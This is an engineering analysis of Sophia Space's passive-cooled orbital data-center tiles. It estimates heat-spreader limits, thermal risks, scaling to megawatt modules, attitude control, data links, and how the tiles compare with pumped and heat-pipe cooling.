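The application's 25-watt processor covers 51 square centimetres, so a is about 4.0 centimetres. Its 817 square centimetres of tile make b about 16.1 centimetres, and the term in brackets is 0.92. A graphite spreader half a millimetre thick, with a conductivity of 1,500 watts per metre per kelvin, gives a temperature drop of about 5 degrees. Aluminum of the same thickness, at 205 watts per metre per kelvin, gives about 36 degrees.

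The formula treats everything directly under the chip as one temperature. If the heat enters evenly across the chip's footprint, the centre would be 2 or 3 degrees warmer than the formula gives with graphite. But the formula also adds the full temperature drop to the radiator's average temperature, which already includes the warm middle. This slightly overstates the result and roughly cancels the first error.

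With a reflective gap, the radiator behind this processor would average about 19 °C, and the base of the processor would be at about 24 °C. The base would reach about 52 °C with a plain gap and about 69 °C with no break. If the spreader were aluminum instead of graphite, the base temperatures in these three cases would be about 55, 83 and 100 °C. NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin Series Thermal Design Guide* (2022) sets a limit of 80 °C for the metal plate that carries heat away from a small computing module of the kind Sophia Space plans to use. A tile with small chips can stay within that limit with either a poor thermal break or an aluminum spreader, but not with both.

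### Why the chips have to be small

Heat has to spread further in Sophia Space's tile than in the application's example. Payload reports that each TILE can power four Nvidia Jetson Orins, so each Orin has a quarter of a square metre. The most powerful standard Orin module, the AGX Orin, draws up to 60 watts and loses its heat mainly through a contact area of 75 by 73 millimetres. Spreading that heat through half a millimetre of graphite would give a temperature drop of about 18 degrees.

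Four modules at 60 watts draw 240 watts per tile. With a reflective gap, the radiator would average about 5 °C and the plate on each module would be at about 23 °C. According to NVIDIA, the chip is hotter than the plate by 0.36 degrees per watt when work is spread evenly across the module. At 60 watts, that adds 22 degrees and brings the chip to about 45 °C. This should leave plenty of thermal margin, since NVIDIA recommends keeping the chip below 99 °C, the temperature at which the module starts to slow its clock, and the module resets at 105 °C.

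But the 240 watts is well short of the 400 that each tile would have to use for a 2,500-tile array to use a megawatt. NVIDIA's *Step into the future of industrial grade edge AI* describes a sturdier version of the module that draws up to 75 watts, but four would still use only 300. The large array would need more processors per tile or more powerful ones. With four 100-watt processors, the radiator would average about 35 °C and the temperature drop across the same graphite would be about 30 degrees, so the base of each processor would be about 65 °C.

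The server version of Nvidia's H100, a data center chip, draws up to 700 watts. At the application's 306 watts per square metre, it needs about 2.3 square metres of tile, both to generate its power and to radiate its heat. If that heat enters a half-millimetre-thick graphite spreader through the same 51 square centimetres, the formula gives a temperature drop of about 380 degrees across the spreader.

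That figure is an overestimate, because the hot middle would radiate much more than the cold edge, so less heat would have to travel outward. With this correction, the calculated temperature at the base of the chip is still well above 200 °C, and the chip would shut down long before reaching it.

The drop grows faster than the chip's power. A 700-watt chip has 28 times the power of a 25-watt one, so 28 times as much heat has to flow outward, and it also has to flow further. The drop is 78 times as large. A thicker spreader brings it back down, but the mass rises in proportion:

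| Chip | Tile area per chip | Drop across 0.5 mm of graphite | Graphite thickness for a 30-degree drop | Graphite per kilowatt of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 W (the application's example) | 0.08 m² | 5 degrees | 0.08 mm | 0.6 kg |
| 60 W (Jetson AGX Orin) | 0.25 m² | 18 degrees | 0.3 mm | 2.8 kg |
| 700 W (data center chip) | 2.3 m² | 380 degrees | 6.3 mm | 47 kg |

The spreader for a single 700-watt chip would weigh about 33 kilograms, or about 47 kilograms per kilowatt. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an analysis of what a competitive orbital data center would need, puts the solar cells, energy storage and radiators together at 29.4 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. A graphite sheet thick enough for large chips would exceed that total on its own.

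With half a millimetre of graphite and a temperature drop of 30 degrees, the largest practical chip draws about 90 watts. Doubling the thickness to 1 millimetre, or accepting a drop of 60 degrees, raises this to about 155 watts. Heat pipes, which the application also allows, would raise it further because they carry heat along their length with very little drop. These limits apply only to a solid spreader, which is the version the application prefers.

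Small chips also make the tile easier to fold. Each chip's patch of the spreader radiates all the heat the chip produces, so no heat flows outward across the patch's edge. A hinge or gap therefore interferes with cooling only if it cuts through a patch. With 25-watt chips, the designer can place a fold about every 29 centimetres, whereas a 700-watt chip would need an unbroken sheet about 1.5 metres across.

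The main suppliers of AI chips are instead packing them closely together. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes an enclosure for low orbit that holds 72 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, which Nvidia announced with SpaceX on 1 December. Such a design has to carry its heat a long way to reach enough radiator area. The tile avoids this problem only by giving up dense clusters of large chips and the very short connections those clusters use to train and run the largest AI models.

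### What could make a tile too hot or too cold

**Tilt.** A tile that points slightly away from the Sun loses a little power and stays cool, because its back remains in shade until it has turned more than 90 degrees. A spacecraft that lost control and turned its back to the Sun would be in more danger, because its cells would stop producing power and its radiator would absorb sunlight. A radiator with fresh white paint absorbs about a fifth of the sunlight and would settle at about 8 °C. A black radiator works just as well in the shade, but in full sunlight it would reach about 124 °C, and the thermal break would keep that heat from escaping through the front. White paint is therefore safer, although it darkens with age.

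**Aging coatings.** Radiation, ultraviolet light and oxygen atoms wear down surfaces in low orbit. If the radiator's emissivity fell from 0.9 to 0.8, a 278-watt tile would run about 7 degrees warmer, and at 0.7 about 16 degrees warmer. The University of Arizona offers a license for a coating, described in *Radiation-Hardened Nanophotonic Thermal Emitters with Spectral and Angular Selectivity*, that is meant to survive these conditions and absorb less infrared from the Earth. Blocking the Earth's infrared completely would cool this tile's radiator by only 11 degrees, so durability would be the better reason to license the coating.

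**Poor contact.** Payload quotes DeMillo describing the cooling system as a "heat spreader that's pushed up against an aluminum alloy radiator". Surfaces pressed together touch at only a few points. On the ground, air in the gaps carries some heat across, but in orbit the gaps are empty. NVIDIA calls good contact with its module's plate critical and leaves the customer to supply a soft, heat-conducting filler. With a good filler, a 60-watt module runs only about 2 degrees hotter than it would with perfect contact. If launch vibration or repeated heating and cooling worked a 25-watt processor completely loose, nobody could tighten it, and it would have to reach about 290 °C to shed its heat by radiation alone. This is the most likely of the faults considered here to destroy a chip on an otherwise cool tile.

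Work can concentrate heat in one corner of a chip. NVIDIA's figure for the 60-watt module rises from 0.36 to 0.77 degrees per watt when only part of the chip is busy, which would bring the chip in the example above from 45 °C to about 69 °C. Uneven work between tiles is less of a risk. Alkalai told GeekWire that the tiles share only data. A busy tile therefore can't pass its heat to an idle neighbour, but it also can't draw more power than its own cells and battery supply, which limits how hot it can get.

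An idle tile can get too cold, because its radiator keeps losing heat after its processors stop producing it. Behind a good thermal break, the electronics would fall to about −74 °C, while the solar cells would rise to about 122 °C because they keep the energy they would have sent to the chips. Aerospace America reports that Sophia Space sets aside some power to keep the batteries and memory warm, and an idle tile has hundreds of unused watts available for this. Software that moves work between tiles still has to avoid leaving any of them cold.

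**Eclipse.** At 800 kilometres, a dawn-dusk satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on every orbit for about ten weeks of the year, or roughly 1,000 times. The longest eclipse lasts about 17 minutes. If the processors shut down for that long, a tile with 5 kilograms of electronics, spreader and radiator per square metre would cool from 9 °C to about −36 °C. The solar cells, which have very little mass, would drop from 100 °C to far below freezing within minutes.

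NVIDIA warns that repeated temperature changes weaken solder joints, and leaves it to customers to limit those changes. Some versions of the application's tile include batteries that could keep the processors working, and therefore warm, through even the longest eclipse, which would prevent most of the temperature change on the chip side. Nothing can do the same for the solar cells, so their joints have to survive the full temperature change.

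Several of these conditions can occur together. In one such case, a tile at the implied 400 watts has four 100-watt processors, a reflective gap and a radiator worn to an emissivity of 0.8, and the Earth is at its largest view factor. The radiator would reach about 51 °C and the base of each processor about 81 °C, slightly above the limit for NVIDIA's current module. The same tile with four 60-watt modules would be about 40 degrees cooler. The first product therefore has a wide margin, but the denser tile that Sophia Space needs for its large array would have no margin in these conditions.

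### How much of the power reaches the processors

DeMillo told Payload that a TILE can use 92 percent of the energy it generates for computing, compared with 66 to 72 percent for systems that use active heat pumps. The application's example uses a lower efficiency of 80 percent for power conversion alone.

If both percentages are shares of the cells' output, they conflict, because a tile that loses 20 percent in conversion can deliver at most 80 percent to computing. Sophia Space may have found better converters since the application, as some lose only a few percent. Or the 92 percent may be computing's share of the power left after conversion, with the other 8 percent going to heaters and other overheads. In that case, computing would get 0.8 × 0.92, or about 74 percent, of the cells' output, only slightly above the range DeMillo gave for actively cooled systems.

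Aerospace America's account of DeMillo's talk doesn't settle this. It says that "HVAC systems and computing" use about 92 percent of a terrestrial data center's power, and that the passive design reduces "that figure" to 8 percent, with the rest going to computation. Read literally, the 8 percent would include computing, even though computation also gets the other 92 percent. The article most likely means that overheads take 8 percent in orbit, but it doesn't list what they include.

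The share of a tile's power that goes to computing also depends on what counts as computing. In the application's example, six 25-watt processors, two in each of three quads, draw 150 of the tile's 259 watts, or 58 percent. The rest goes to conversion losses and to the support quad, including its switches and battery. A company could fairly count memory and switches as computing, as terrestrial operators usually do, but a customer who wants to know how many processors a tile can run needs the wattage available to the processors alone.

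These losses have little effect on the radiator's temperature, because the wasted power becomes heat in the same tile, but they leave less power for computing. A 1-megawatt module would have 920 kilowatts for computing by the company's figure, 800 using only the application's conversion efficiency, and about 740 if both losses apply.

### Testing the thermal objection

Many engineers and physicists doubt that anybody can cool a large data center in orbit. *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on the physics blog nanoscale views, objects that a vacuum is an insulator. Pan (2026), in *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges*, argues that cooling may be the biggest obstacle the industry has yet to face. Cefalo (2026), in *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor*, complains that spacecraft programs tend to ask late where the heat will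 go. That complaint doesn't really fit the tile, because its shape follows from the heat balance. Alkalai also calls cooling in space "a very tough problem to solve" in the news release printed by Pipeline.

An article on SpaceWar gives figures for the objection. The International Space Station's radiators reject 70 kilowatts from 422 square metres, or about 166 watts per square metre, while promoters of orbital data centers quote a theoretical 780. A tile has to reject 278 to 400 watts per square metre. At the station's rate, the application's 60-metre module could reject about 600 kilowatts instead of 1 megawatt. That would be a serious shortfall, but the data center would still work.

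The station's radiators fall short of theory by a factor of about 4.7. If a tile did the same, its radiator would have to reach about 130 °C and the chips would fail, but that factor seems far too pessimistic for a tile. SpaceWar attributes the station's shortfall to structural mass, plumbing losses and the angle of the panels. A tile has no plumbing, and its radiator stays in the shade. Part of the gap also probably comes from comparing radiators at different temperatures, since the station's ammonia loops run close to freezing. A tile radiator that performed 40 percent worse than theory would settle at about 48 °C, which small chips could tolerate.

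SpaceWar also estimates that each square metre of a large AI chip gives off about 11,000 times as much heat as a square metre of radiator can reject. Like the 380-degree drop calculated above, this is a good argument against placing such a chip on a thin sheet, but the argument is much weaker for small chips. The application's processor card produces only 16 times as much heat per square metre as its patch of radiator loses, and half a millimetre of graphite can spread that. Forethought estimates that light passive radiators made of carbon fiber could reject 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. The graphite in the application's example would manage about 270, before counting any separate radiator layer. Forethought says nobody has deployed radiators this good at the size a data center would need.

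*The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports a broader criticism from Slava Turyshev, who works at JPL, where the tile originated. Turyshev argues that companies are basing business plans on rough calculations that look promising but miss physical constraints. The estimates here are open to the same criticism because they treat the tile as flat and uniform and assume its materials perform as well in orbit as their handbook values suggest.

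In a published sizing of the whole system, however, Turyshev calculates that 1 megawatt of computing power needs 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of new solar cells. The application's module has 3,600 square metres of each, so by this measure it has 44 percent more radiator area and 36 percent less solar area than it needs. Enlarging the module to 5,640 square metres would provide enough power and spread the heat over a larger radiator, which would settle at about −16 °C.

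## Building a data center out of tiles

Each tile powers and cools itself, so a chip should run at about the same temperature on a sheet of 3,500 tiles as on a single tile. The design in the application therefore scales up by combining tiles into modules and modules into a data center. Figures in this section without a named source were calculated for this report. Those that depend on mass assume 5 kilograms per square metre, because the application doesn't give a module's mass.

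### From one tile to 100 modules

At the power density of the processor example in *Space-Based Data Centers*, the application's 259-watt tile would be about 92 centimetres on a side.

A module is 60 metres square. The satellite bus, 2.5 metres square, sits at the centre and handles navigation, propulsion and communications. It is surrounded by solar cells that serve only the bus, which fill a square 8 metres on a side, and then by the switches that connect the tiles, which extend the square to 10 metres on a side. Tiles cover the other 3,500 square metres. They would generate between 0.9 and 1.07 megawatts, depending on whether each 259-watt tile takes up a full square metre or slightly less. This agrees with the application's figure of about 1 megawatt.

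A data center consists of 100 of these modules, following one another around the same orbit at an altitude of 800 kilometres. They are not physically connected and fly about a kilometre apart, forming a line roughly 100 kilometres long that is described in the application as a "string of pearls". To expand from 100 to 150 megawatts, the operator would add 50 modules.

According to the application, the 100-megawatt version performs about 600 exa-operations (600 billion billion operations) per second. The application's example processor performs 200 trillion operations per second on 25 watts, or 8 trillion per watt. At that rate, processors using all 100 megawatts would perform 800 exa-operations per second. Three-quarters of the quads are used for computing, and three-quarters of 800 is 600.

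This leaves out the application's own conversion losses. With six processors on each 259-watt tile, 100 megawatts would power about 2.3 million processors and reach about 463 exa-operations. Both totals are peak rates for integer arithmetic. Real programs usually run well below the peak because processors spend much of their time waiting for data.

The application also gives the data center 100 petabytes of storage. That is about 260 gigabytes per tile, as much as a basic laptop.

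### Sophia Space's three sizes

The three product tiers described in Aerospace America are much smaller than the data center in the patent application. The largest, with about 2,500 tiles, would be a single module as the patent uses the term. The table shows each tier's power with four 60-watt Jetson AGX Orins on every tile, and at 400 watts per tile, the level implied by Payload's figure of 1 megawatt for the largest array.

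| Product | Area | Processors | Power at 240 W per tile | Power at 400 W per tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tile | 1 m² | 4 | 240 W | 400 W |
| About 40 tiles | 40 m² | 160 | 9.6 kW | 16 kW |
| About 2,500 tiles | 2,500 m² | 10,000 | 600 kW | 1 MW |

One rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in a data center on the ground draws about 120 kilowatts. The 40-tile array would have at most about an eighth of that power, and the largest array would have enough for about eight racks. If each of the ten satellites in the SLI financing deal carried 40 tiles, the constellation would have at most 160 kilowatts.

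AIChief describes the largest structure as 50 metres by 50 metres, the area of 2,500 one-metre-square tiles. It also describes the megawatt as "computing power". If 92 percent of the electricity goes to computing, as DeMillo says, each tile would have to generate about 435 watts. Its solar cells would have to convert 32 percent of the sunlight into electricity, up from an already demanding 29 percent at 400 watts.

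Published dimensions for a single tile differ. AIAA's *Space-based Data Centers Patent Obtained by Sophia Space, Caltech* (2026) gives one metre by one metre by one centimetre, citing the company, and Payload gives the same dimensions. AIChief gives the same width but a thickness of "a few centimeters". The thicker version may be more realistic for early hardware, because a standard AGX Orin with its metal plate is more than a centimetre thick. A one-centimetre tile would need a thinner module or a custom board.

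In *Sophia Space wins a patent for cool orbital data centers*, Boyle gave a third figure, describing the tiles as 4 inches square with four processors each. That size is certainly wrong for the whole tile, because a 4-inch square receives only 14 watts of sunlight and could generate about 4 watts, too little for even one Orin. The version now on GeekWire omits the measurement. An AGX Orin is about 4 inches long, so the number may have referred to one processor module.

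### Folding, unfolding and reaching the orbit

A module has to launch folded. The application cites flexible circuit boards and two existing designs for large solar arrays: MegaFlex, which opens like a folding fan, and MegaROSA, which unrolls. Redwire, which owns the roll-out technology, agreed in September to work with Sophia Space, according to the company (Sophia Space, 2026).

The roll-out arrays that astronauts began adding to the International Space Station in 2021 are about 19 metres by 6, so a module would have roughly thirty times the area of one array. It would also be harder to pack, since a solar array is a thin blanket and a tile contains rigid chips. But the joints between Sophia Space's tiles only have to carry structural loads and optical fibers, whereas a pumped cooling loop across folding panels would need flexible, leakproof pipes at every joint.

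DeMillo told Payload that the 2,500-tile array should fit inside the nose of a Falcon 9. The tiles are a centimetre thick and would stack into 25 cubic metres, a fraction of the space available. Mass is the tighter limit. At 5 kilograms each, the tiles would weigh about 12.5 tonnes, not counting the bus, hinges or propellant. A Falcon 9 can lift up to 22.8 tonnes to low orbit if SpaceX does not recover the booster, but considerably less to a sun-synchronous orbit.

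The application assumes a Starship-class rocket that can deliver about 100 tonnes to an altitude of 500 kilometres. One launch could carry five 18-tonne modules, and a full data center would take twenty launches.

Each module would unfold at an altitude of 500 kilometres and use its four electric thrusters to climb to 800. These thrusters use very little propellant but push very gently. The example thruster in the application produces 0.10 newtons, about the weight of two sheets of paper. With all four pushing in the same direction, an 18-tonne module would take about twelve weeks to make the climb. The bus's dedicated solar array would generate about 16 kilowatts, enough to run all four thrusters, which draw up to 4 kilowatts each.

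### Holding a 60-metre sheet towards the Sun

The thrusters also keep the module in position and facing the right way. In the application, a thruster mounted a metre from the module's centre of gravity turns it with a torque of 0.10 newton-metres, about 80 times what the module needs. The thruster therefore runs for one-eightieth of the time, or about 18 minutes a day.

This appears far too optimistic for a module that always faces the Sun. The application doesn't explain its required torque of 0.00124 newton-metres, which is about what the pressure of sunlight would produce if the force acted 8 centimetres from the module's centre of mass. Gravity produces a much larger torque. The Earth pulls slightly harder on the module's near edge than on its far edge, and this difference tends to turn the module unless it lies exactly in the plane of its orbit.

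For a thin, uniform square sheet that keeps facing the Sun, the average torque over one orbit is

τ = (3/2) n² (mL²/12) sin δ cos δ

Here n is the orbital rate in radians per second, m is the mass of the sheet, L is the length of its side, and δ is the angle between the sheet and the plane of the orbit. At 800 kilometres, n is 0.00104. At the worst time of year, δ is about 32 degrees, and the average torque on an 18-tonne module is about 3.9 newton-metres. That is about 3,000 times the application's figure and nearly 40 times what one of its thrusters can supply. Even a module a fifth as heavy would need about eight of those thrusters running continuously.

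There are at least two ways around this. Thrusters at the edges of the sheet would have a lever arm of 30 metres, and a pair of them could supply 6 newton-metres, although they would use more propellant and bend the sheet. The operator could instead leave the module lying in the plane of its orbit, where the pulls on its edges balance. Sunlight would then strike the module at an angle, which would reduce its power by up to 15 percent in the worst season, when the eclipses also occur. This orientation would also stop the radiator's view of the Earth from swinging during each orbit. The second option seems better, but the module would fall short of 1 megawatt for part of the year.

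Alkalai told GeekWire, "Our benefit is really scalability," and argued that collecting all the heat in a central bus becomes almost impossible above a certain power. His argument about heat is good, because a larger sheet doesn't lengthen the path from any chip to its radiator. But the torque from gravity depends on mass times the square of the width, so on a sheet of constant thickness it grows with the square of the area. A 60-metre module has 90 times the area of a 40-tile array and about 8,100 times the torque. Ordinary reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by changing their own spin, could easily handle the torque on the 40-tile array with help from magnetic coils.

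Larger sheets are also less stiff. If the thickness stays the same, the period of a sheet's slowest vibration grows in proportion to its area, so if a 40-tile array flexed once a second, a full module would take a minute and a half. The control system would have to push gently enough not to make the module sway. It wouldn't have to keep the sheet perfectly flat, however, because a tile tilted 10 degrees away from the Sun loses only 1.5 percent of its power.

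Drag is manageable at 800 kilometres. A sheet lying in the plane of its orbit travels edge-on through the thin air, and even at a tilt of 32 degrees, the average drag on it would be only about a thousandth of a newton in typical conditions. At 400 kilometres, the lowest altitude in the application's range, the tilted sheet would need about three thrusters running continuously to stay in orbit.

These problems are a reason to build smaller modules, and the tiles would cool equally well in a module of any size. Nine 20-metre modules would have the same total area as one 60-metre module, and each would experience 1/81 of the torque on the larger one. But if each still needed 100 square metres for its bus and central switches, the share of each module's area without tiles would rise from 3 percent to 25 percent. The application doesn't explain the choice of 60 metres.

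### From a tile to the ground

Inside a module, switches on the support tiles or quads connect nearby processors. Larger switches around the bus combine traffic from these switches and pass it to core routers in the bus, which communicate with other modules and the outside world. The application shows relay satellites at about 500 kilometres forwarding data to receivers on the ground.

Companies already sell optical data relay services. Kepler opened one in August, according to Jamison's *Kepler Launches Commercial Optical Data Relay Service* (2026). Working optical links in space now reach 10 gigabits per second (SatNews, *Space-Based Optical Communications Scale to 10 Gbps as Operational Deployments Replace Radio*, 2026).

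Ten gigabits per second is plenty for text. A 500-word chatbot answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, so one link could carry about 400,000 answers every second. But large data transfers would be slow. Filling one module's 1-petabyte share of the storage would take nine days, and filling the whole data center through a single link would take two and a half years.

Distance adds little delay within the data center. Light crosses the kilometre between neighbouring modules in about 3 millionths of a second and the whole string in a third of a millisecond. Signals take longer to reach a particular user. The string passes over any one place for at most about 15 minutes at a time, and when it is on the far side of the Earth, relays would add at least 75 milliseconds in each direction.

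### Sharing data but not power

In the patent application, support tiles can power other tiles, which requires electrical wiring between tiles that Sophia Space's product doesn't have. The two designs are compatible if each tile includes its own support quad with a battery, so that power passes between quads but not between tiles. However, four processors don't divide evenly among three computing quads, so the product probably has a different internal layout.

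The choice affects how much battery capacity the spacecraft needs. The 100 watt-hour battery in the application can power one 259-watt tile through the longest eclipse, which lasts about 17 minutes. If one support tile powered itself and three compute tiles, the same battery would last less than 6 minutes, and lasting the whole eclipse would take a battery about three times as large. A 400-watt TILE with its own 100 watt-hour battery would last 15 minutes, so it would have to slow down slightly before the eclipse ended.

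Keeping the tiles electrically separate prevents a short circuit in one from shutting down its neighbours and saves the mass of copper cables. However, a tile with damaged solar cells can't draw power from the tile beside it, even if that tile is idle, so its processors may be unusable even when they are undamaged.

### How SOOS responds to heat and failure

No technician can visit a module to replace a failed part, so Sophia Space relies on software called the Sophia Orbital Operating System (SOOS). DeMillo told GeekWire that it takes the place of "an IT person". It schedules work, installs updates and security patches, and monitors the temperature and workload of every tile.

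DeMillo says that SOOS manages heat across the tiles. No heat passes between them, but SOOS can move the work that produces it. If a tile runs hot, SOOS can give its next tasks to a cooler one, and the hot tile cools as its processors draw less power. If a quad or a whole tile fails, SOOS sends its work elsewhere and routes data around it.

The software should have time to react when an entire tile starts to overheat. An extra 100 watts would at first warm a one-square-metre tile by only about 1.3 degrees a minute. To move a running task, the software must copy the contents of the old processor's memory to the new one. Copying 64 gigabytes, the full memory of the larger AGX Orin, takes about 51 seconds over a 10-gigabit link. A sudden failure would leave no time to do this, so the task would have to restart from its last saved copy.

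A data center made of thousands of tiles can keep working as many of them gradually fail. If 3 percent failed each year, about 83 percent would still be working after six years. SOOS would help much less when shared equipment fails. A failed support quad could cut off the three computing quads that depend on its switch, and a failed bus could disable thousands of healthy tiles at once. The application doesn't describe a backup bus.

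### Replacing modules and avoiding debris

Sophia Space expects to refresh the hardware about every six years and operate a data center for 30, Aerospace America reports. The patent application describes replacing whole modules rather than individual tiles. The old module reduces its power, notifies the others that it is leaving and has its network addresses removed so no more data goes to it. It then uses its thrusters to leave the formation. A new module arrives, unfolds and moves into the gap, or the others rearrange to make room.

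Keeping 100 modules working on a six-year cycle means replacing about 17 a year, or one every three weeks. Over 30 years, the operator would build and launch 500 modules. Each generation could use newer chips, but when a module with a few hundred dead tiles was replaced, the operator would have to discard its thousands of working tiles too.

The procedure works only if the old module can still steer. If its bus failed, it would drift. Two modules whose orbits differ in height by 1 metre move about 130 metres closer together or further apart each day, so a dead module could reach its neighbour in about a week. The neighbour could move out of the way, but the dead module would stay in orbit for more than a decade.

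The application describes 800 kilometres as an altitude with low congestion. Relatively few working satellites fly there, but it is one of the worst altitudes for debris, partly because an Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided at about 790 kilometres in 2009. If a fragment large enough to disable a tile hit each square metre once in 10,000 years, a module would lose a tile roughly every three years, and the whole data center would lose 36 of its roughly 350,000 tiles a year. Those losses would hardly affect the computing, but each impact could create more fragments, and a larger object could tear through the sheet or destroy the bus.

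Brookings lists maintenance, size, weight and the growing risk of collisions among the limits on orbital data centers. These limits become more serious at the scale some supporters have in mind. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), a University of Virginia report, says that staying competitive in AI will take terawatts of power. One terawatt would require a million of the modules in the patent application.

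### Which AI work suits many small chips

A tile can hold only small chips unless its heat spreader becomes very heavy, so its usefulness depends on how well a job can be divided among many small chips. The easiest jobs need little or no communication between chips. For example, a thousand processors can each scan a different satellite image for ships or smoke. Sending the results to Earth instead of the images also greatly reduces data traffic.

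Most of the uses DeMillo has described are of this kind, including tracking ships, mapping wildfires and rerouting aircraft around bad weather. Weather forecasting is more demanding because conditions in one region affect the next, so processors have to exchange results. In October, Sophia Space (2026) announced a research agreement with MIT Lincoln Laboratory on weather modeling in space.

A tile could run a chatbot, but slowly. A model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) fits in an AGX Orin's 64 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. The processor has to read nearly all the parameters to produce each word or piece of a word. The Orin reads about 205 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 7 words or pieces per second for one user. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second and could produce more than 100. Serving several users at once would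 raise the total output of both chips.

Larger models would have to be split across tiles. A model with a trillion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes and would need two or three. Each processor could handle a few of the model's layers and pass a small result to the next, so the links between tiles could carry the data. The user would still wait longer for each word than with large chips.

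Training a large model is the worst fit. In the standard method, each processor works on different examples, then all of them combine their corrections to the model before continuing. For a model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, the corrections total 60 gigabytes. Sending them once takes about 48 seconds over a 10-gigabit link, but less than a tenth of a second at the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with its neighbours. Some newer methods combine corrections only every few hundred steps, which would help, but each processor would still need enough memory for its share of the work.

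Nvidia designed the Kyber Galaxy enclosure with SpaceX, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026). Its large chips sit close together, so it is better suited to the jobs that tiles handle badly.

The application suggests three kinds of data center: one for quick responses, one for work that can wait, and one for keeping data safe from disasters on the ground. The design best suits work that can wait, especially if the data is already in orbit. Quick responses would require relays or several data centers spread around the Earth, because a single string can't communicate directly with any given city for most of the day. Safe storage needs few processors, so a spacecraft built mainly to power and cool chips would be an expensive way to provide it.

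## Choosing between passive tiles, heat pipes and pumped coolant

A chip on a tile loses its heat through the patch of radiator directly behind it. Most other designs for orbital data centers use pumped liquid or heat pipes to carry the heat to a separate radiator. The designer can then pack large chips together and run the radiator hotter, but has to launch the plumbing and keep it working. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations, which use the same emissivity (0.9) and infrared from the Earth as the tile estimates.

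### Pumping heat to a separate radiator

In a pumped loop, liquid flows through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that presses against the chip. The liquid warms by several degrees, then flows to the radiator, where it gives up its heat in tubes in the panels. A pump returns it to the chips. The liquid expands as it warms, so the loop also needs a small tank to hold the extra volume.

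The International Space Station is the largest flown example of pumped cooling. Water collects heat inside the cabins and passes it through heat exchangers to two loops of ammonia outside. Ammonia suits the outside loops because it doesn't freeze until about −78 °C, but it is poisonous, so it stays out of the cabins. Pumps send the ammonia through large radiators on the station's central truss.

Pumping coolant takes little electricity. A rack of 72 large AI chips gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat. Liquid ammonia that warms by 10 degrees would carry that heat away at a flow of about 2.4 kilograms per second. A pump that raises the pressure by two atmospheres at 50 percent efficiency would draw about 1.7 kilowatts, or 1.4 percent of the heat moved.

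DeMillo's comparison, in which active systems have only 66 to 72 percent of their power left for computing, therefore doesn't apply to a simple pumped loop. DeMillo was describing systems with heat pumps, which compress a vapor, as a refrigerator does, so that the radiator can run hotter than the chips. Heat pumps use a lot of power, and Forethought's *Will we really put data centers in space* concludes that they are more trouble than they are worth.

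### Heat pipes and the limit of the wick

A heat pipe needs no pump because its wick pulls the condensed liquid back to the hot end, much as a paper towel draws up water. This pull is weak, and friction increases with the pipe's length. Engineers therefore rate heat pipes in watt-metres, the heat carried multiplied by the distance. A common aluminum pipe filled with ammonia might be rated at 150 watt-metres and weigh 0.3 kilograms per metre. It could carry 150 watts over one metre, but only 15 watts over ten.

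That is plenty within a tile. A solid graphite spreader for a 700-watt chip would weigh about 33 kilograms, while five heat pipes joined by a thin layer of graphite would weigh about 5 kilograms in total. The pipes, each 1.7 metres long, could fan out from under the chip across its 2.3 square metres of radiator, with half a millimetre of graphite to spread the heat between them. The temperature would drop by about 5 degrees across the graphite and perhaps 10 more where heat enters and leaves the pipes.

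The heat pipes would make the tile harder to fold, because each large chip would need a stiff panel about 1.5 metres across. The tile would also need heaters to keep the ammonia in the pipes from freezing, because the electronics of an idle tile would cool to about −74 °C, only 4 degrees above ammonia's freezing point.

Heat pipes are impractical for carrying a whole rack's heat across a large satellite. Moving 120 kilowatts over 10 metres would take about 8,000 pipes with a total mass of 24 tonnes. Loop heat pipes, which have a wick only at the hot end and return the liquid through a smooth tube, can carry about a kilowatt over several metres. They would help with a few large chips, but a rack would still need more than a hundred of them.

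### A hotter radiator with two faces

The back of a tile radiates from one side, because the solar cells cover the other. A separate radiator can stand edge-on to the Sun and radiate from both sides. It can also run hotter, because the liquid or vapor brings the heat to it with only a small drop in temperature. For a radiator at 60 °C (333 K), with about as much of the Earth in view of each face as a tile has, the net heat lost per square metre is

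2 × 0.9 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 333⁴ − 95 ≈ 1,160 W

The 95 watts are the infrared that the two faces absorb from the Earth. The table separates the effect of the extra face from the effect of temperature.

| Radiator | Net heat lost per m² | Area per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|
| Tile, one face at 9 °C | 278 W | 3.6 m² |
| Separate, two faces at 9 °C | 552 W | 1.8 m² |
| Separate, two faces at 40 °C | 886 W | 1.1 m² |
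| Separate, two faces at 60 °C | 1,160 W | 0.86 m² |

At 60 °C, the separate radiator needs about 2.7 square metres less area per kilowatt than the tile, a 76 percent reduction. But Forethought puts the practical ceiling for the coolant at 40 to 60 °C, because current AI chips run 15 to 25 degrees hotter than the liquid and slow down at around 83 to 85 °C.

A separate radiator needs less area than a tile's, but it doesn't make the spacecraft smaller. It adds 0.86 square metres per kilowatt to the area of the solar wings, while a tile's radiator occupies the back of solar cells that the spacecraft needs anyway.

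Solar wings can be smaller than tiles of the same output, though. A wing with nothing behind it radiates from both faces and settles at about 45 °C, some 55 degrees cooler than the cells on a tile. Silicon cells produce more power at that temperature, so a silicon tile would need roughly 20 to 30 percent more cells for the same output. Each kilowatt would therefore require 3.6 square metres of tile, or about 2.8 to 3 square metres of solar wing plus 0.86 square metres of radiator. The total areas are almost equal, so the choice has to depend on mass, chips and reliability.

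### What the radiators weigh

Forethought estimates that the station's radiators shed about 13 watts of heat per kilogram and projects about 175 to 360 for lightweight panels. Engineers designed the station's radiators in the 1990s, with little commercial pressure to save mass, and the ammonia can be as cold as about −40 °C when it leaves them. At that temperature, even a perfectly placed two-sided panel would emit only about 300 watts per square metre.

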